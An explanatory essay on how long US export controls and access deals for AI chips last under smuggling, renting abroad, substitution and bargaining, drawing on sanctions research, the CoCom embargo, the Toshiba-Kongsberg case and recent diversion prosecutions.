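# How long AI chip export controls and chip access deals last when other countries evade them and bargain over them

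## What AI chip controls and access deals are, and what makes one durable

An export control bars sellers from sending certain goods to certain foreign buyers without their government's permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wants the chips to develop AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The United States also makes access deals, which let some other governments have the chips if they accept conditions such as security safeguards or investment.

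Governments and companies subject to these controls and deals smuggle chips, rent them abroad, build substitutes, or trade a concession in another dispute for looser rules. Durability is how long a control or deal stays in force and keeps having its intended effect. A control or deal can stay in force after it stops having that effect.

### Why a few firms can be a point of control

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Engineers train it by running text or images through it, measuring how far the output is from what they wanted, adjusting the weights to reduce the error, and repeating. Almost all of this computation is matrix multiplication. An AI chip is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications in parallel. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips to train a leading model.

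When a chip runs a finished model, which engineers call inference, fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. The model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each one. Chipmakers therefore mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. According to IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank), Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same processor die, but the H200 is better at inference because it has six memory stacks instead of five, and of a more advanced type.

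Very few companies can make any part of an advanced AI chip. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of them. TSMC depends on tools from American and Japanese firms and on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A government that can instruct or pressure about a dozen companies in five places can therefore strongly influence who gets the finished chips.

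*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs because the runs need physical sites that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, which is impossible with an algorithm once it is public. Computing operations can also be counted. Ansari adds that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes such governance possible is narrowing. This is a judgement from a literature review, not a measurement, but the direction is hard to dispute because target states have strong reasons to build their own supply chains.

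Concentration also has a drawback for the controlling state. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, compete with its newer Blackwell generation for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. If that capacity is the bottleneck, every Hopper chip made for China displaces some Blackwell production for American and allied buyers.

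### How an American rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover American goods wherever they are. The foreign direct product rule can extend them to foreign-made goods, such as chips from a Taiwanese plant. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* brings a foreign-made item under US law if the item is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of such technology. A "major component" means any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The rule is very broad because hardly any leading plant runs without American tools.

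Suppose a Chinese company designs its own AI processor and orders it from a foundry (a contract chipmaker) in Taiwan. No American firm takes part in the sale, but the foundry uses American machines. US law therefore covers the processor if it is powerful enough to be on the control list and the foundry knows it is going to a Chinese company. Whether the foundry then needs an export licence (government permission for that particular transfer) depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

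BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 holds the states under a US arms embargo, including China, and A:5 holds favoured partners. In October 2023 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. It set a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau and a presumption of approval for the others. It also applied the presumption of denial to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 state, to stop Chinese firms from buying chips through subsidiaries in friendlier countries.

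The Entity List restricts exports by user. It names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, and some entries carry a footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule to that organisation. BIS first wrote this version of the rule for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, BIS took the same approach in 2022 against Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. A company can get around the list by trading under a new name.

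End-use controls are based on how an item will be used. A tool that would otherwise need no licence may need one if the exporter knows that it will go to a Chinese plant making "advanced-node" chips, which include logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). These controls depend on what the exporter knows or ought to know, so BIS in effect relies on sellers to investigate their customers. It has tried to shift the burden of proof at the foundries. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can establish otherwise.

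### How BIS measures a chip

To say which chips are too powerful to sell freely, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, that is, by how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. A performance table by Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputing, gives the H100 989.4 trillion 16-bit matrix operations a second. So:

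$$\text{TPP} = 989.4 \times 16 \approx 15{,}830$$

Rounding the speed to 1,000 gives the usual figure of 16,000. The score stays the same at lower precision because speed is multiplied by bit length. The H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, 1,978.9 trillion, and 1,978.9 × 8 is also about 15,830.

TPP excludes the speedup from sparsity, a technique that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which includes that speedup, so using this figure would overstate the chip's TPP. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* mistook 989 trillion, the speed without sparsity, for the speed with it. The article then halved that figure and calculated a TPP of 7,912, half the correct value.

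The main limit in the October 2023 rule is 4,800 TPP, which the H100 exceeds more than three times over. A lower limit of 1,600 applies to chips with high performance density, BIS's term for performance relative to the chip's silicon area. (IFP's remark that the H100 and H200 exceed the thresholds "by almost 10x" only makes sense against this lower limit.) TPP can also be added up across chips, and BIS now uses it for whole data centres. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 750 H100s. Analysts similarly measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply it.

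TPP is a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for training but a poor one for inference, because it leaves out memory. Nvidia cut down its Hopper design to make the H20, which fitted under both limits. Tom's Hardware put the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, a range that tracks the two chips' rated arithmetic speeds. IFP's *The H20 Problem* put it about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP was arguing for a ban on the H20, and the size of the lead surely depends on the model and the workload, but the reasoning is sound because the H20 kept its fast memory (HBM) despite its weak arithmetic. BIS placed controls on HBM itself in December 2024, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes.

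A fixed limit also changes its meaning as chips improve. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace the best chip becomes about 4.3 times faster in three years, since 2^(3/1.43) ≈ 4.3. A limit that stood at just under a third of the H100 would then stand at about a fourteenth of the best chip on the market. The control tightens without anyone touching it, and the seller's reasons to lobby for a higher limit grow at the same rate. (Buyers can make up some of the difference by using more of the weaker chips, at a cost in electricity and networking.)

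On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools. In October 2023 it simplified the chip threshold and widened the list of countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system that would have sorted the world into tiers. In May 2025, under President Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule and extended the controls to remote access, the use of chips in a foreign data centre over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term trend as expansion, "albeit in fits and starts".

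### Denial, and supply on terms

An access deal supplies chips on conditions, and it can rest on the same legal machinery as a denial, which withholds them. BIS can deny chips by requiring a licence and refusing nearly every application. If it requires a licence but exempts buyers it has vetted, a foreign government will offer something in return for the exemption. For example, under the November 2026 rule, chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only pre-approved entities take part in the transaction, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

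A state that withholds chips can still offer to sell them later, but once it has delivered them it has less leverage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to AI models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it disabled the models for everyone. A state cannot withdraw delivered chips this way. They keep working for years, even if the seller regrets the sale, though the seller can still threaten to withhold further shipments, software and support. An access deal is therefore most fragile when the recipient has received what it wanted and expects nothing more.

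### Three measures of durability

The simplest measure of durability is whether the rule still legally binds anyone. But the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 22 months, and exporters knew for the last 18 of them that BIS would not enforce it. It makes more sense to count a rule as out of force once exporters know it will not be enforced.

The next measure is exclusion, the share of restricted computing power that the rule still keeps out. Let *D* be the amount that buyers in the target state would have acquired without the rule, and *A* the amount that they obtain in spite of it, whether by smuggling or by renting. Then

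$$\text{exclusion} = 1 - \frac{A}{D}$$

Smugglers do not publish *A*, and *D* is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, so any estimate of exclusion rests on two guesses.

Finally, the gap is the controlling state's computing power divided by the target state's from all sources, including chips the target makes itself. IFP estimated in December 2025 that unrestricted sales of H200s to China would shrink the American advantage to between 6.7 times and 1.2 times, depending on the scale of Chinese demand and how far developers adopt a 4-bit number format that Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips do not. That range runs from a comfortable lead to near parity, so the outcome is very uncertain. The estimate also counts only processing performance, leaving out the memory that makes the H200 good at inference.

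The measures can give different results. In a hypothetical case, a controlling state bans chip exports to a target state whose companies would otherwise buy 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, and it never amends or relaxes the ban.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in force | Yes | Yes |
| Smuggled in | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Rented abroad | 0 | 45,000 |
| Exclusion | 90% | 30% |
| Made at home by the target state | 10,000 | 30,000 |
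| Target state's new computing power | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Controlling state's new computing power | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gap in new computing power | 20 times | 10 times |

In year 3 the ban has as much legal force as when it was new, but it has mostly failed at exclusion. The gap depends on things that the ban does not affect. If the controlling state had added 3 million H100-equivalents in year 3, the gap would have grown to 30 times, even with the ban leaking just as much. If customs officers and cloud companies had stopped every smuggled chip and every rental while the target state's own factories made 100,000, exclusion would have been 100%, but the gap would still have been only 10 times.

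Something like the rental row has happened. After October 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

Controls weaken in several ways, and each tends to damage a different measure. Evasion, which includes smuggling and renting, lowers exclusion. It can begin before a rule takes effect. When companies asked for longer notice of new controls, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts. Substitution, in which the target country replaces American chips with its own, closes the gap and can do so while exclusion stays high. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction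 that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those that American firms could no longer sell, and BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American firms at a disadvantage. Bargaining weakens legal force. The target state offers something the controlling state wants, or threatens to withhold it, to get the rule relaxed, which diplomats call issue linkage.

The last way a control can weaken is that the controlling state loses the will or capacity to maintain it. This can damage both legal force and exclusion, since the government may repeal a rule, or keep it but lack the inspectors to apply it. A government may lack will even while it is tightening its rules. In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to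 describe its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

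## The incentives to evade and bargain, and how earlier embargoes fared

Traders evade export controls when they expect to profit, and the evasion lasts if a government along the route prefers not to stop it. Governments bargain when they think they can get more by negotiating. Political scientists studied these choices in the trade in gold, copper and machine tools long before governments restricted AI chip exports.

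### The trader's calculation

Suppose a trader buys controlled chips for a price *C* and hopes to resell them in the target state for *S*. With probability *q* the authorities intercept the shipment, and the trader then loses the goods and pays a penalty *F*. The expected profit is

$$(1-q)S - C - qF$$

The trader pays *C* in every case, collects *S* only if the chips get through, and pays *F* only if they don't. Setting the profit to zero gives the interception rate at which smuggling stops paying:

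$$q^* = \frac{S-C}{S+F}$$

Without a penalty this reduces to 1 − *C*/*S*. If buyers pay 1.5 times the purchase price, the authorities must intercept a third of all shipments to remove the profit. If buyers pay double, they must intercept half. Either would be a remarkable rate for any customs service. Penalties bring it down:

| Penalty, as a multiple of the purchase price | Break-even interception rate, resale at 1.5 times | Break-even interception rate, resale at 2 times |
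|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% |
| 20 | 2% | 5% |

Suppose a shipment costs $1 million, resells for $1.5 million, and has a 10% chance of being intercepted. Without a penalty, the trader expects to make $350,000. With a $5 million penalty, the trader expects to lose $150,000. But if the resale price is $2 million, the trader expects to make $300,000 even with that penalty.

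One limitation of the formula is that it treats the resale price *S* as fixed. If enforcement drives some smugglers out, chips become scarcer in the target state and *S* rises until the remaining smugglers break even, at *S* = (*C* + *qF*)/(1 − *q*). With 10% interception and a penalty of five times the purchase price, the break-even price is about 1.67 times the purchase price. Moderate enforcement therefore works like a tax on smuggled chips, and it ends the trade only if the break-even price exceeds what buyers in the target state will pay.

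A penalty also deters only a trader who has something to lose. A large server maker that breaks the rules risks its whole legal business, so its *F* is enormous. A newly registered company with no assets and a director who can leave the country risks little more than the shipment. Smuggling will therefore probably shift towards small middlemen, with large firms selling to them whether or not they suspect that the chips will be smuggled.

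Finally, the authorities may punish a trader years after the goods arrive. If *p* is the chance of later punishment, the last term becomes *pF*, and a state can deter smuggling by prosecuting afterwards even if it never intercepts any shipments. Prosecution alone doesn't recover the chips that get through.

### The third-country government's calculation

A third country is a state that is neither the controlling state nor the target, but through which the goods can pass. Its government has a sum of its own to do. Let *R* be what the trade brings in (port fees, taxes, jobs) and *A* the value of staying on good terms with the target. On the other side is *L*, what it would cost the country to lose its own supply of controlled goods, multiplied by *r*, the chance that the controlling state really would cut it off. The government has reason to tolerate the trade as long as

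$$R + A > rL$$

If the trade and the goodwill are worth $300 million a year and a cut-off would cost $3 billion a year, the government should act only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 10%. A country that is building an AI industry on American chips would lose a lot from a cut-off (*L* is large). But it sees the chance of one (*r*) as low, because it knows that cutting off a partner would hurt the controlling state's own exporters and damage a relationship that the controlling state values for other reasons.

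Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) gives the most developed account of governments that undercut other countries' sanctions. Early distinguishes states that trade with a sanctioned country for profit from states that give it aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Aid is expensive, so few states give it. Trade is profitable, and private firms do most of it while their governments protect them or ignore what they do.

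Early's main case is the United Arab Emirates, through which American goods reached Iran for about thirty years. In 1994 the Emirates formed a defensive alliance with the United States, and the trade with Iran then grew faster. He argues that each time Washington tightened its sanctions in the 1990s, it mostly increased the profits of traders in Dubai.

In 2012, after the European Union cut Iran off from the main network for international bank messages, Iran took payment for natural gas in Turkish lira and used the money to buy gold. Turkey's gold exports to the Emirates rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Emirati rules let a traveller bring in 50 kilograms at a time, so couriers legally carried the gold in their hand luggage. The 36 tons that Turkey sent in August would have taken about 720 trips. The gold then disappeared among the thousands of Iranian-owned businesses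 in Dubai. The United States responded by sanctioning anyone who traded precious metals with Iran, which curbed Turkey's part in the scheme.

Turkey is a NATO member and the Emirates were an American ally, which is typical. *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* (Early, 2009) examined 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that the sanctioning state's close allies were more likely than other states to trade on the target's behalf. In the terms above, an alliance lowers *r*. The allies also tend to have large, open economies with something to sell.

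### How often sanctions succeed

Economic sanctions succeed 23 to 34% of the time, according to Early, who cites one dataset by Hufbauer and colleagues and another by Bapat and Morgan. Robert Pape has argued that the true rate is probably in single digits. Early also analysed 96 American sanctions cases from 1950 to 2002. Nearly two thirds failed, and the failed sanctions lasted almost nine years on average.

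*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) reports how third parties affected those 96 sanctions cases. If even one state sharply increased its trade with the target after the sanctions began, the sanctions became 30% less likely to succeed in a given year, and the United States became 7% more likely to give up. When a target's foreign aid rose by about $230 million, sanctions were 9% less likely to succeed that year and 41% more likely to end in failure.

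These changes are relative to a low annual rate, so their effect builds slowly. If sanctions have a 5% chance of succeeding each year, they have about a 40% chance over ten years. Cutting the annual chance by 30%, to 3.5%, lowers the ten-year chance to about 30%. Cause and effect are also uncertain, because traders may flock to rich, stubborn targets that would have held out anyway. Early's year-by-year measure of trade helps with this problem but probably does not remove it.

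The low success rate may also partly reflect which cases scholars count. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a target that would rather concede than endure sanctions has good reason to concede when threatened, before any are imposed. Suppose 40 of 100 threatened targets concede at once, and 18 of the other 60 yield after the sender imposes sanctions. A scholar who counts only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 30%, even though 58% of the threats worked.

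A bigger problem with applying these success rates to chips is that the datasets count sanctions as successful when the target changes its behaviour. A chip control can succeed without any such change by China, provided the chips stay out. The success rates are therefore better evidence about what the United States can extract in a negotiation than about whether a control keeps its effect. Third-party trade bears on a control more directly, because it makes the restricted goods easier for the target to get.

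### Hubs, and what happens when states exploit them

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a state might expect to control trade between foreigners. In its account, global networks of money, data and production tend to concentrate because large firms have lower costs, users join the networks that others already use, and well-connected firms learn faster. A few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for profit, but the governments with legal authority over them gain the power to watch what passes through them (the "panopticon effect") and to cut others off from them (the "chokepoint effect").

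To use a hub against other countries, a government needs suitable domestic institutions as well as legal authority over the hub. In Farrell and Newman's comparison of two networks, the United States and its allies could both read bank messaging traffic and exclude countries from the network, as they did with Iran. On the internet, American agencies could collect enormous amounts of data from American companies, but the government had no legal means of making those companies cut other states off. Their theory does not extend to oil, which has too many sellers for any one point to control the market.

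On this account, advanced chips are a good candidate for control because few firms make them and the foreign direct product rule gives Washington legal reach over plants in Taiwan. But Farrell and Newman also argue that using a hub this way gradually weakens it. States stay in a network only while it does them more good than harm, and a state that has been cut off, or fears it will be, starts to look for a way around the hub. They give the example of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. When the United States initially decided to cut ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, four years before the October 2022 controls, the Chinese government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers altogether.

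Farrell and Newman expect the greater damage to come from allies, who control hubs of their own or could credibly build alternatives. They say they cannot predict precisely what rivals will do, and their theory does not indicate whether erosion takes five years or fifty, so it leaves most of the question of durability open.

### Why rivals concede less than friends

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) opens with two cases in which the harsher sanctions failed and the milder ones worked. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions that cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product. Nearly every country cooperated, and a military threat backed the sanctions, but Iraq did not give up any Kuwaiti territory. A year later the United States, acting alone, refused Israel $10 billion in loan guarantees until it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories.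 The pressure helped bring down the Israeli government, and the next one agreed to the freeze.

Drezner's explanation is that both sides look ahead. Giving in costs the target whatever it concedes now, and it also makes the target look weak and leaves it with less to bargain with next time. If it expects many more quarrels with the same opponent, that future cost is large. If it expects few, it can treat the demand as a one-off and weigh the immediate costs. The sender reasons in a similar way, and so it is quicker to threaten a rival, even at some cost to itself, because hurting the rival has a value of its own. The model predicts this pattern:

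| | Few future conflicts expected (allies) | Many future conflicts expected (rivals) |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions cost the target much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Costs are closer to even | Sender makes no threat | Minor concessions |

So a sender uses sanctions most against the states that will concede least. If Drezner is right, the United States should not expect to buy much from China by offering to loosen chip controls or threatening to tighten them, and China should not expect to buy much from the United States with its own threats. Whatever the two do trade will tend to be small, or easy to reverse. Friendly governments that want chips should accept heavier conditions than China would, because they have less reason to fear that Washington will use each concession against them later. (That reason weakens if Washington starts treating its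 friends as rivals.)

### Bargains that neither side can promise to keep

An agreement can also break down after both sides have signed it. The economist Raymond Vernon described one way this happens in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and Eden, Lenway and Schuler restate it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). A foreign company considering a mine can go elsewhere, so the host government offers it generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it cannot leave without losing its investment, and the host can raise taxes, demand a share or seize the mine. The host also needs the company less as local people learn the business. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms become obsolete.

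Chile nationalised its American copper mines in 1971. Anaconda, which had made no domestic allies, received no compensation, while Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment. However, Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* found that bargains in manufacturing, unlike those in extraction, had no built-in tendency to shift in the host country's favour over time. It used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Eden and colleagues explain that manufacturing technology keeps changing, and a company that can supply a steady stream of new products keeps the host dependent on it. In the Mexican car industry, the government's bargaining position was strongest at the start and weakened as the foreign carmakers became part of the economy.

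A data centre full of American chips, in the Gulf or anywhere else, has features of both. Its buildings and power lines are as immobile as a mine, but its chips become outdated quickly. If the best chip doubles in speed every 1.43 years, the rate given earlier for Nvidia's data-centre chips, then after five years the installed chips run at about 9% of the speed of the newest. A host that wants to stay near the frontier has to go back to the supplier for newer chips.

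This is one half of a commitment problem, in which neither side can bind itself not to reopen the deal. The host may drop the security safeguards once the chips arrive. The supplier may elect a president who cancels the next shipment. No court can hold either government to its word, so each keeps the deal only while keeping it pays. Suppose the host expects new chips worth *V* each year, and let δ be the weight it puts on next year relative to this one, including its doubts about whether the deal will still exist. Future deliveries are then worth

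$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}V$$

to the host today, and it will break the deal if it can gain more than that by doing so. With δ at 0.9 the future is worth nine years of deliveries. If the host thinks there is only an even chance each year that the deal survives, δ is at most 0.5 and the future is worth one year of deliveries or less. An unreliable supplier therefore gives the host a reason to cheat, even if the host was perfectly willing to comply at first.

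One remedy is to deliver the chips in stages, so that each side always has something left to lose. This works less well if everyone knows which delivery is the last, because a supplier who expects the buyer to stop complying after that delivery has less reason to make it. An open-ended promise to supply each new generation of chips avoids this problem but never settles the matter.

### CoCom, the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

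One test of these theories is the technology embargo run by the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted Western sales to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. Governments agreed on CoCom in November 1949 and ended it in 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a body with no treaty and no power of enforcement. Its members, which by 1953 included Japan and most of NATO, followed rules that they had agreed unanimously and in secret.

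CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods with possible military uses. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which included items such as computers and machine tools. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception, and representatives met weekly in Paris to consider the requests. A single objection could block a sale. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War?* calls this a de facto veto and notes that the United States used it most.

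The embargo loosened anyway. By one estimate the industrial list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 in 1958. After that its length changed little, but the value of exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, partly through inflation. American exporters accounted for about half of that value, although the United States had the strictest national controls and a reputation for defending the embargo. American firms led the world in computers and were often the only supplier, so they had the most sales to lose.

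Washington lost influence over its allies in a way similar to Vernon's bargain, because its threat to cut off aid had no force once Europe had recovered. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was larger than the aid. The Battle Act required the government to stop aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods east, but the government never did so. When an ally made a forbidden sale, approving an exception in Paris gave the president grounds to let the aid continue.

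Yet CoCom outlived this leverage by decades, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that Europeans and the Japanese still thought it useful in 1979. Presumably they too feared the Soviet Union enough to want it. That fear also explains the swings in how strict CoCom was. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to allow no exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies, and in 1981 President Reagan got them to agree to the first ministerial meeting in 25 years. This fits Drezner's expectation that allies concede more than rivals do.

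Because CoCom's members had to agree unanimously, its rules were hard to tighten or loosen, and they fell behind the technology. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that disputes had kept outdated machine tools on the list for 17 years. The members still banned exports of personal computers that an East European could buy in any large Western city and carry home. Europeans complained that the list was too long to enforce and was damaging the committee's credibility. In the terms used earlier, CoCom's legal force was excellent. Nobody knows how well it achieved exclusion, though the case that made it notorious suggests that exclusion was patchy for the goods that mattered most.

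### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Smoother propellers make submarines quieter, and cutting a large propeller smoothly enough takes a milling machine that can move along many axes at once. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of machines with more than two axes. In the early 1980s Soviet buyers acquired eight of the banned machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by the Toshiba Corporation.

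King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links approached Toshiba Machine through a small Japanese trading company. In 1981 Toshiba Machine sold four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million, and told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a simpler model for a civilian electricity project. In 1983 it sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls, labelled as spare parts, and its specialists installed them in Leningrad. The Japanese and Norwegian governments approved the exports because both firms lied to them.

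Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar order in the 1970s and then, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, watched a French competitor apparently fill it. When the Soviets came back, the company's president told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". He may have judged the odds fairly well. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that Norwegian investigators later found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 such machines over ten years. These sales fit Early's finding about allies, in this case within the alliance's own embargo.

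In the trader's formula, *q* was zero because every machine arrived. The punishment came in 1987, after the sales were noticed by an employee of the trading company, the Pentagon or both (accounts conflict). Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a loss that King's College London puts at over $100 million. The two contracts were worth $28.1 million. If the lost exports would have earned the same profit margin as the contracts, the deals would have been worth making as long as the company put its chance of being caught below about 28%. A lower estimate would have been reasonable, since so many competitors were apparently getting away with it. This calculation leaves out the damage to the parent company, where two executives resigned and whose radio a member of Congress smashed in public.

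Other penalties in Japan were milder. The National Academies list a company whose staff took oscilloscopes and signal analysers to China for nearly four years, marked as personal belongings on business trips. The government barred the company from exporting for three months.

Congress wanted to punish Toshiba and Kongsberg directly. Reagan objected that the real weakness was in the allies' export control systems, which allied governments had to repair (Reagan Library, 1987). Congress legislated anyway, and the U.S. Code came to include sanctions for serious breaches of CoCom rules committed after 23 August 1988. The United States thus raised *F* for foreign firms without waiting for their governments to act.

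Estimates of the cost to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion. The range is that wide mostly because nobody could measure the harm. Even the lowest estimate is about 35 times what the Soviets paid for the machines.

### Where chips differ from machine tools

Most of the incentives carry over to chips. Sellers still compete for orders and rely on their governments believing them, third countries still profit, and the controlling state's own exporters still press for exceptions. But the supply of chips is much more concentrated. At least five of America's allies could make a good milling machine, so a company that refused an order could expect a competitor to take it. No ally has a firm that could replace Nvidia and TSMC. A third country can pass on their chips but cannot offer its own, and if Washington cuts it off, it cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. That raises *L* well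 above anything Sweden or Switzerland faced when they sold goods on CoCom's lists.

The quantity an evader needs also matters. Eight machines were enough to change Soviet submarines, and they would have kept cutting propellers for decades. A developer who wants to train a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips, and newer ones a few years later, so the smuggling has to continue. If each shipment has a 10% chance of interception, a network that ships every month for two years has only an 8% chance of never losing one. It can still make money throughout, particularly if it trades under a new name after each loss.

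Other differences make chip controls easier to evade. A milling machine that weighs over 200 tonnes needs a ship and a crane to move it and foreign engineers to install it. Chips travel in ordinary freight, and one H100 looks like any other. A Chinese company can also rent chips in Malaysia and use them remotely, which nobody in Leningrad could have done with a milling machine in Osaka.

Chips lose value within a few years, but this protects the controlling state less than it seems to. Whoever trains a model on them keeps the weights after the chips are outdated or the lease ends.

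## Smuggling chips through third countries

Smuggling AI chips usually starts with an ordinary sale. A server maker or distributor sells the chips to a company in a third country that is allowed to have them, and that company sends them on to China. Export officials call this diversion. Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described several such schemes in detail, but courts have so far established only a small part of what the prosecutors allege. The size of the whole trade is known only from estimates, which are very uncertain.

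### How diversion works

Servers, machines that usually hold eight chips each, account for most of the money in chip smuggling. A customer in China tells a broker what it wants. The broker finds or sets up a company outside China to place the order, and that company tells the seller that it is the end user, the party that will run the machines. The seller delivers them to a warehouse in a country such as Malaysia. A freight company then ships them to China in different boxes, and a reseller or broker passes them to the customer.

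Some of the front companies are simple. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested* describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly bought Nvidia chips for shipment through Malaysia and Thailand and never handled any real estate. Prosecutors allege that its first two shipments took 400 A100s (the generation before the H100) to China. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, in which the defendants allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them through Thailand. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found the same features across five prosecutions: buyers that looked legitimate, a stop in Southeast Asia, and new labels on the goods.

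The first sale is lawful if the buyer tells the truth about the end user. Lying about the end user and shipping the chips onward without a licence both break American law. But *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures the world's AI computing power, points out that selling the chips inside China is not illegal. Resellers there can therefore advertise. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 stores. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time.

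Resellers charge between 1.5 and 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Its list of cases has one order that cost about $50 million and resold for $103 million, and another that went from $180 million to $230 million, a markup of only 28%. Leaving out penalties, the break-even interception rate was about 50% for the first order and 22% for the second. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers made about $140 million on just three reported deals. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

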